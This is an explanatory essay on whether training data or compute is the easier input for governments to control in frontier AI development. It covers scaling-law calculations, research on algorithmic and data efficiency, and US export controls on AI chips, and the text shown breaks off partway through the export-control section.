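# Data or compute: which input to frontier AI training is easier to control

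## The inputs to training and what it means to control them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write text and computer code, interpret images and work with software tools. Making one takes three technical inputs: data for the model to learn from, algorithms that set how it learns, and compute, which means both the computation used in training and the hardware that supplies it. Governments that want to slow, steer or monitor the growth of AI capabilities have focused mostly on compute. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. A year later a presidential order, which the next administration revoked, required American developers to report training runs that used more than a set amount of computation. Training data has received much less attention as a means of control. The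 usual reason given is that anyone can copy data and AI models can increasingly generate it.

That reasoning is partly right, but it doesn't show how much restricting either input would hurt a developer who could reach the same result in other ways. The answer also depends on the purpose of the restriction.

### How developers make a model

The model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers show the network examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. The result is a file of weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of this file at about one terabyte for the top openly released models, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

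According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, developers begin by gathering data from across the internet, removing duplicates and converting the rest into a standard form. They may also remove chosen material, such as instructions for making weapons, which is called data filtering. They count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

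In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict this data, for instance by repeatedly guessing the next token in a passage. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks and behaviour. Developers may train it further on a small set of chosen examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and reward the model when an automatic check finds its result correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by early 2026 improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model (inference), and less from size alone.

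Models now generate some training data, which is called synthetic data, as opposed to data that people wrote or recorded. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the largest training run known in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common for training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand H100s running at that speed would take about two months, and longer in practice because they have to wait for data and for one another.

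All three inputs have grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about fivefold for the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models and 2.5-fold for the size of datasets. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, which is called an efficiency gain. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, and researchers describe the resulting improvement in performance with formulas called scaling laws. Data also determines what the model learns about, and a training run's electricity use does not reveal whether that is poetry or virology.

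### Four tests of an input

The fullest argument for acting on compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They judge an input by whether outsiders can notice it (detectable), whether someone can deny it to a particular user (excludable), whether an inspector can count it (quantifiable), and whether only a few firms supply it.

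Compute does well on each criterion. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts by their estimate, before networking, storage and cooling, and it needs an industrial building with permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to anyone else. Chips come in whole numbers and have measurable speeds. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

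Data is different because it is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for everyone else. Once a holder publishes a dataset, anyone can download it and pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". They rate the inputs and the resulting model as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
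|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and they suggest data is easier to control than the usual summary implies. Data scores low on detectability and concentration of supply, but middling on the other two tests. The middling score for excludability probably averages over very different kinds of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies open government data as non-excludable, a company's proprietary data as excludable, trained weights as excludable until they leak, and AI training corpora as varying. Training data includes both web archives that anyone can fetch and the private usage logs of a coding product,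 which a government could plausibly keep from a foreign developer.

Compute's "high" rating for detectability also needs qualifying, because it applies to hardware more than to training. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but most such buildings house general-purpose computers, and the images don't show what those computers are doing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding this out would require the owner to monitor and report the work.

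### The case for data

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, concede nearly all of this but still want governments to act on data. They acknowledge that data is non-rival, often non-excludable, easy to copy without loss, open to tampering, and easy to hide, since storing and moving it takes minimal hardware.

One of their arguments is that scarcity of good data "creates natural control points", which policymakers could use to hold the growth of models to a pace that society can manage. Larger training runs need more data, and the estimates they cite suggest that suitable public data will run out between 2026 and 2032. After that, extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains unless a developer finds new data.

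Their other main argument is that a rule on data can remove dangerous material before a model learns from it. Compute limits restrict training resources regardless of what the model is learning, and tests of a finished model come after it has learned. Data rules can also apply at several points along the supply chain. Producers of hazardous data could plant canary tokens, unique strings that help them detect unauthorised use. Data vendors could verify their customers' identities and share them with the government. Developers above some threshold could be required to disclose their datasets to an outside evaluator.

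The scaling argument is the weaker of the two. Hausenloy and colleagues say that data needs grow roughly in proportion to compute, but the growth rates above, 2.5-fold for data and fivefold for compute, are much closer to a square-root relation, so a data shortage would limit training later than they imply. Data can also be scarce without being easy to withhold. The public web may be finite, but the leading developers already have copies of it. If scarcity does create a control point, it must be in data that developers have yet to obtain, such as private archives or work they commission from experts. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves doubt that control over data will last. A developer can generate synthetic data in secret, without any producer or vendor for a regulator to watch, and methods that learn more from less data would make a sufficient dataset smaller and easier to conceal.

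*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls data the "more durable" focus for policy because smaller models with large or high-quality datasets can match bigger ones. This premise is a good reason to distrust rules that look only at compute, but it doesn't show that anyone can control the data. Gupta and Reddie recount in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that the policy scholar Ben Buchanan, whose "AI triad" gave the three inputs their common name, thought data was "overvalued and overhyped" as a strategic choke point.

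### What developers can use instead

A government may easily restrict an input but achieve little if developers can replace it. The case for controlling either data or compute is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how much capability developers would lose after adapting.

Efficiency gains are the main substitute for compute, and estimates of their size vary widely. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a government sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply, and bans all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because it judges models beyond that point dangerous. Three years later, at the low rate, a developer could reach the same capability with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would still occupy a thousand H100s for six weeks at full speed, and an inspector would have a fair chance of finding them. At the high rate,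 the developer would need only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a week's work for a single H100 that an inspector would have no chance of finding.

It is unclear whether progress would continue at either rate under a ban, since researchers need compute to discover better methods. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow such discovery dramatically. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict some of the research as well.

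Some of what is called algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly another factor of ten, and suggests that most of the fall might come from better data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* takes the same view of pretraining and leaves open whether synthetic data can extend the supply. If they are right, better data is the main way around a limit on compute. That seems a stronger reason for regulators to care about data than the finite size of the web, though the estimates behind it are very uncertain.

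Distillation can yield comparable capabilities for substantially less compute, and fine-tuning an existing model typically takes under 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists gains that don't require changing the model: longer computation at the time of use, software built around the model, and access to restricted assets. A limit on training data would not restrict any of these, but a limit on chips would partly restrict the first, because long computation also needs hardware.

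Advocates of compute controls reply that replacement matters less than it seems. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Efficiency gains let more people reach any fixed level of capability, and controls on compute can only delay that. But the developers with the most chips benefit from the same gains. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with large amounts of compute, whom a government can still regulate through their hardware.

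### Four aims

How far that reply helps depends on what a government wants. To slow all developers, it has to limit absolute capability, and any replacement for the restricted input undermines that goal. Heim and colleagues suggest a mild version, in which governments release or hold back a public reserve of compute to adjust the overall pace. The regime in Barnett is much stricter: a ceiling on training runs, all but small clusters moved into monitored data centres, close tracking of new chips, limits on research, and inspection by rival states. Controlling data does little to slow all developers unless they depend on material they neither hold nor can generate.

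Slowing one country or firm is a less demanding aim, because the target only has to fall behind the others. It depends on being able to exclude the target from an input. This is hard with non-rival data, because a government could keep a public dataset from one firm only by keeping it from everyone. Chips work much better, as long as the government still wants to withhold them. In December 2025 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200-class accelerators to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that this reversal happened because officials had never defined the harm they meant to prevent, which left the limits open to commercial bargaining.

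Data may be the better input to control when the aim is to block one dangerous capability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Gupta and Reddie add military cases. Ukrainian forces run small models on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, and a dataset of Chinese origin called *Zhousidun* is used to train a detector for radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A compute ceiling aimed at frontier models would not cover such systems, and one low enough to cover them would also cover many harmless ones. Their specialised data sets them apart. The American reporting order of 2023 reflected this in a small way by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

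Finally, a government may only want to see what developers are training. Excludability then doesn't matter, because the government doesn't need to deny anyone access, but the two inputs supply different information. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. They can often tell training from inference too, since a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. A government could use this information to work out the size of a training run. To learn what the model is being trained on, it would need to know what is in the dataset, and would have to rely on the developer to disclose that honestly.

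Barnett resists distinctions this fine, arguing that steering or slowing AI requires largely the same monitoring systems as halting it. That is probably true for a government that wants high assurance about everything trained on its territory. It is less true of narrower measures. Customs officers can stop a shipment of accelerators without knowing what the buyer would have trained, and a rule that keeps certain pathogen data out of training sets works without anyone counting chips, as long as developers obey it.

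## How compute and data turn into capability

If a government limits a developer's data or compute, the developer's loss of capability depends on how far the other input can make up for it. Researchers understand this trade-off best for pretraining, where a short formula predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on.

### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. The field knows it as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to its recommendations:

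L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for the third term, the extra loss from limited data. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which a developer can lower with more inputs.

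A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, relates compute, C, to the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. For every training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model must therefore use fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and data should each grow roughly with the square root of compute.

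A developer short of compute therefore can't make up for it with more text of the same kind, because every extra token takes compute to process. Better data could help, but the formula has no term for data quality.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the reported formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. With the refitted constants the law becomes:

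L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### A tenfold cut in each input

For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, at 20 tokens per parameter, the two formulas give a model of 289 billion parameters and a dataset of 5.8 trillion tokens. If a government cut the developer's compute tenfold, the developer could shrink the model and the dataset by the same factor. If the developer instead kept its compute but lost nine-tenths of its data, it could use the spare compute to train a model ten times larger.

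| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| A tenth of the compute | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.143 |
| A tenth of the data | 2.9 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.126 |

The compute cut raises the reducible loss by half, and the data cut raises it by a third. Losing nine-tenths of the data raises the reducible loss here about as much as a fivefold cut in compute.

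I wouldn't rely on that ranking, because it depends on the constants. With the constants Hoffmann's team first published, the two cuts raise the loss from 0.148 to almost the same level, 0.210 and 0.207. The data cut also leaves the enlarged model with only 0.2 tokens per parameter, where the formula is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit because their losses were much higher than the formula predicted. So the true loss from this strategy is probably well above 0.126.

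Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. The differences here look tiny next to the irreducible 1.8, and the compute cut lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token only from about 15% to about 14% (as a geometric average). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. It then compared models within three Llama families, each of which Meta trained at several sizes with one recipe. On average, a tenfold difference in compute went with a difference of about 0.39 on the scale. The best models from any developer were improving by about 0.55 a year, so a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to roughly eight months of progress at the frontier, or between six and ten months depending on the Llama family.

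That conversion describes only pretraining, and much of what developers now do falls outside it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for that stage.

The constants also depend on the dataset and experiments used to fit them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to several datasets. On Wikipedia alone, the constant A was 4.26 million when the test runs scaled tokens and parameters together, and 239 when they did not. The worked example is also an extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the law had about 16 billion parameters. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors far outside the fitted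 range were about six times those of a newer formula, but the two were nearly equal in another test that used more of the data.

Data matters more than the example suggests, because the 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the cost of training. A developer also has to pay to run the model for its users, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers therefore rarely train deployed models at that ratio. They choose smaller models and more tokens, in some cases 2,000 per parameter. At that ratio, the 10²⁵ FLOP run would process 58 trillion tokens. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run would face a data shortage much sooner than one who only wants the lowest loss for its compute.

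### Stretching scarce data with compute

A developer that lost nine-tenths of its data could train on the remaining data several times, which would be better than building an enormous model.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repeating training data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They ran about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the data. Four passes over the same text were nearly as good as one pass over four times as much. Their largest model's final loss was 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after a single pass over 178 billion. Each pass after the fourth helped less, and after about 16 passes the gains shrank quickly.

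They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing D with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. When R is very large, D′ approaches a limit of about 16 times U, and further repetition adds almost nothing.

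In the worked example, ten passes over the remaining 0.58 trillion tokens would be worth about 78% of the original 5.8 trillion. If the developer kept its model at 289 billion parameters, the refitted law would give a reducible loss of 0.099, barely above the starting 0.095. That estimate is too low, because Muennighoff's team also discount parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data, and do so more steeply. Including this discount puts the loss above 0.103, though probably still below the 0.126 from enlarging the model. Either way, a tenfold cut in data hurts this developer much less than a tenfold cut in compute.

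A model trained on the same text too many times overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise that text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula for D′ does not account for this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how far a developer with unlimited compute could get before overfitting. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the loss rise again, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

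Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. The second was an ensemble, in which the researchers trained several models separately on the same data and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models and estimated a best possible loss of 3.17, against 3.75 with ordinary methods. Reaching 3.17 with ordinary methods would have taken 5.17 times as much data.

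The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, showed a smaller gain, equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. By a rough estimate, it used about ten thousand times the compute of a single, compute-optimal pass over the same text. Distilling an ensemble into one model an eighth of its size kept 83% of the improvement. The finished model takes less compute to run, but the developer still has to train the ensemble first.

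The researchers also tried the approach on mathematical text, starting from an existing 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from a smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), which the comparison run did not use.

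It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier training. The experiments on web text used at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier run uses, although the savings held roughly steady across the sizes tested. Other methods may get more from limited data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly one token after another, benefit more from repeated data than standard language models do.

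For a regulator, the amount of compute needed to replace missing data matters more than the method. Compute can replace a good deal of missing data. The first few passes over the existing data do this with little extra compute, but the amount needed then rises rapidly. A restriction on data would therefore have little effect on a developer with plenty of spare chips and more on one already short of them.

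### How fast the inputs grow

As noted earlier, training compute grows about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. That is close to the ratio in the Chinchilla law, under which developers should use about 2.2 times as much data when compute rises fivefold. The supply of new text hasn't kept up. Kim and colleagues cite growth in web text of only 3% a year, so they expect developers to have more and more compute for each unique token.

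Figures for compute have become less reliable since 2024 because companies publish less about their training runs. The trend in training compute may also have changed. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Cunningham and colleagues report that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the historical trend for the largest runs. Those runs can grow faster than the stock only by using a growing share of it.

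Final training runs account for a small part of developers' chip use. Cunningham's team report an estimate that these runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. A shortage of chips would affect both final runs and experiments, whereas a cap on the size of a training run would not restrict the experiments.

Efficiency gains are harder to measure. Ho and colleagues first used the three Llama families to estimate how much a model improves with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same. They then attributed to better algorithms and data any improvement in the best models that compute could not explain. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because the estimates from the three families differed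 so much. Epoch AI also tried to count post-training, and its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The same data suggest that if a developer's compute stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would still raise its models' scores by about 0.3 points a year on Ho's scale, a little over half the recent pace at the frontier. This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without growth in compute. Whether it would depends on where the gains come from.

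### How much of the gain is better data

Researchers used to call these gains algorithmic progress, which implied that they came from better network designs and training methods. Epoch AI points out that this is odd if taken literally. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so gains of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, and the two designs are not different enough to explain that.

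Training data has changed a great deal. Early models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to produce examples of the tasks they want a model to master. The data company Surge AI had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025. Qwen3, a Chinese model released after Llama 2, is far better than it despite a nearly identical architecture, which suggests that data contributed to the improvement. Qwen3's training data was larger and much closer to the mathematics, programming and test questions used to judge models. This comparison is informal, however, and does not control for other differences.

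The podcast experiment, published in September 2026, did try to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text. The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The latest was the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

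Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as a twelvefold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. That is about 1.5-fold a year for data and 1.2-fold for recipes. The two gains can't be cleanly separated, because changing both together gave only about fifteenfold over the whole period, or 1.57-fold a year, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

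There are good reasons to doubt that frontier models would show the same pattern. Small models have little capacity, so filtering out junk helps them a lot. Large models can absorb more junk, and they need so much text that strict filtering would force many repeated passes over what remained. A test this small also misses some recipe improvements, because their purpose is to keep very large training runs stable. An older comparison suggests that data has a smaller effect. At 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

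The evidence seems to show that better data is a large part of the efficiency gain, but not how large. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

A government couldn't easily stop developers from using better data to get around a limit on compute, because the data collections and most of the methods in the experiment are public. It might still withhold private material, such as the practice environments that companies commission for reinforcement learning.

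The gains from better data may not last. Public datasets are mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and a developer can only improve a fixed stock of text so far. Better data also sometimes saves less compute than it appears to, because when a large model writes training data for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. A developer without access to a large model could not repeat the result.

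### Gains that depend on scale

A different explanation for the missing factor of a million is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and undid its improvements one at a time, such as the method for adjusting weights and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of these improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the modern architecture, improved it only 7.9-fold at that small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate results.

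They then compared architectures at different scales. Before 2017, the standard language model was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Its replacement, the Transformer, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once and underlies nearly all language models today. The LSTM needed about eight times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, part of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new ideas may have come from developers training Transformers with more compute.

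They extended these trends to a run of about 10²² FLOP, which matches the trend among notable models by 2023 but is far below that year's largest runs. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM contributed 352-fold, and the Chinchilla result, which corrected earlier advice that put too much of any extra compute into model size and too little into data, contributed 3.7-fold. Improvements that worked equally well at all scales contributed 2.6-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

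Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Developers would no longer get larger gains from their existing ideas by increasing compute. They might also miss new ideas, since an invention that helps only in large training runs can look useless in a small test.

How long a compute limit remains effective could depend heavily on whether past gains came from data, from scale or from a steady supply of new methods. Suppose a government freezes the largest permitted training run, and a developer tries to match a model that had needed ten times the permitted compute. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold gains a year, this would take one year. If only the scale-independent gains in Gundlach's reconstruction continued, at 2.6-fold in eleven years, it would take more than 25 years. Adding better data to those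 gains, at the 1.5-fold a year from the small experiment, would shorten that to a little under five years. All three estimates are very rough.

I suspect the true figure is nearer the short end. Gundlach's team trained no language model with more than 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the team extrapolated its LSTM trend across five orders of magnitude. The result is sensitive to the slope of that trend. Gundlach's team also ran no experiments on datasets and did not study post-training. Its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and data could account for much of the difference.

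The effect of a compute cap also depends on its level. A cap at today's frontier would still let researchers test ideas in very large runs, and an invention that works well at that scale would lower the compute needed for models beyond the frontier. Only a much lower cap would prevent researchers from discovering such inventions. This fits the earlier finding that compute caps would have to be very tight to slow discovery dramatically.

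### Whether small developers catch up

Scale dependence favours the developers with the most chips, but diminishing returns reduce their advantage. The Chinchilla law implies that each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will eventually eliminate most of the advantage of spending more. If that is right, a government could keep a rival short of chips for years and still see it produce nearly equivalent models.

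They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends the same $1,000 on every training run. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms that get 2.8 times better. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Loss depends on compute as follows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The leader and the meek developer start with the same budget. By these equations, the leader's advantage peaks at a loss difference of about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, and to 0.01 after twenty. The leader keeps improving, but its loss is approaching the floor of 1.7 and the meek developer is catching up.

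The result depends most on the assumption that both developers get the same 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms. The same three researchers undermine that assumption in their study of scale dependence. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the rates in that study as about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Putting those rates into the equations raises the peak advantage from 0.20 to 0.36. After ten years the gap is still 0.25, and it takes about twenty years to fall to the level that the original version reaches in ten. The meek developer still catches up eventually, but too slowly to give much comfort to a country under export controls or much worry to the one imposing them.

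A small gap in loss can make a noticeable difference. The gap between the model in the worked example and one trained with a tenth of the compute is 0.05, and by a formula in the same paper, an ideal observer would need about 55 tokens of text, or a few sentences, to tell them apart. Small advantages also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, while one at 80% does so about 11% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find a similar effect in their own model, where a longer chain of steps keeps the leader ahead for longer. They accept that in direct competition, such as games between AI systems, the side with more compute might keep pulling away.

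Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have been scoring closer to the best available. This shows convergence in what people can run cheaply, but large developers may have trained those models. For models that small developers could train themselves, they had to use parameter count as a stand-in for compute. They call those results inconclusive, and if anything the gap stayed constant or grew.

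The argument also assumes that everyone is learning to predict the same human-written text. The leader runs into a floor because there is only so much to learn from that text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data remove the floor, because a developer can keep making harder tasks for its models, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds there. A leading company might then stay ahead through data that nobody else has and the chips needed to produce and use it. The authors suggest that regulators who can no longer rely on compute could turn to data, among other targets. Yet their case for convergence is strongest where all developers train on the same public text, which is also the data a government would find hardest to withhold.

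## How the supply of accelerators is controlled and where it leaks

A developer that lost nine-tenths of its compute would fall roughly eight months behind in pretraining. The United States has been trying to restrict Chinese developers' compute since October 2022, mainly by requiring licences for exports of accelerators. It now has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, though American companies also spend far more on chips. The article also cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American-designed chips will still provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, rent others abroad and get the rest from smugglers.

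### From design to customer

Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. For most layers, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that use it. The factory then cuts the disc into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating.

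A die also needs fast memory beside it, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a single component. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell mount these components in computers, often eight at a time. Data-centre operators use the computers themselves or rent them to cloud customers, who may be in another country and never own a chip.

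| Step | Leading firms | Governments that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and others | United States |
| Lithography | ASML, the only seller of the most advanced machines | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | Taiwan, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, with over half the market in 2025, then Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
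| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus many regional operators | Host country, United States |

The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over many goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues these licences, used its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) to extend these rules to more chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the same set of rules brought HBM under control.

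Host countries could also police their own data centres, but they would risk losing Chinese customers. Malaysia's Johor state has 16 of the country's 27 new data centres, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Most analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expect Malaysia to lose more than its neighbours if Chinese customers leave.

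### Licences from 2022 to early 2026

From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send accelerators above certain performance levels to China, and BIS would normally refuse one. A year later BIS tightened the limits and began to require a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates that requirement to 17 November 2023.

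In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS took a year to confirm that it did.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. The United States imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

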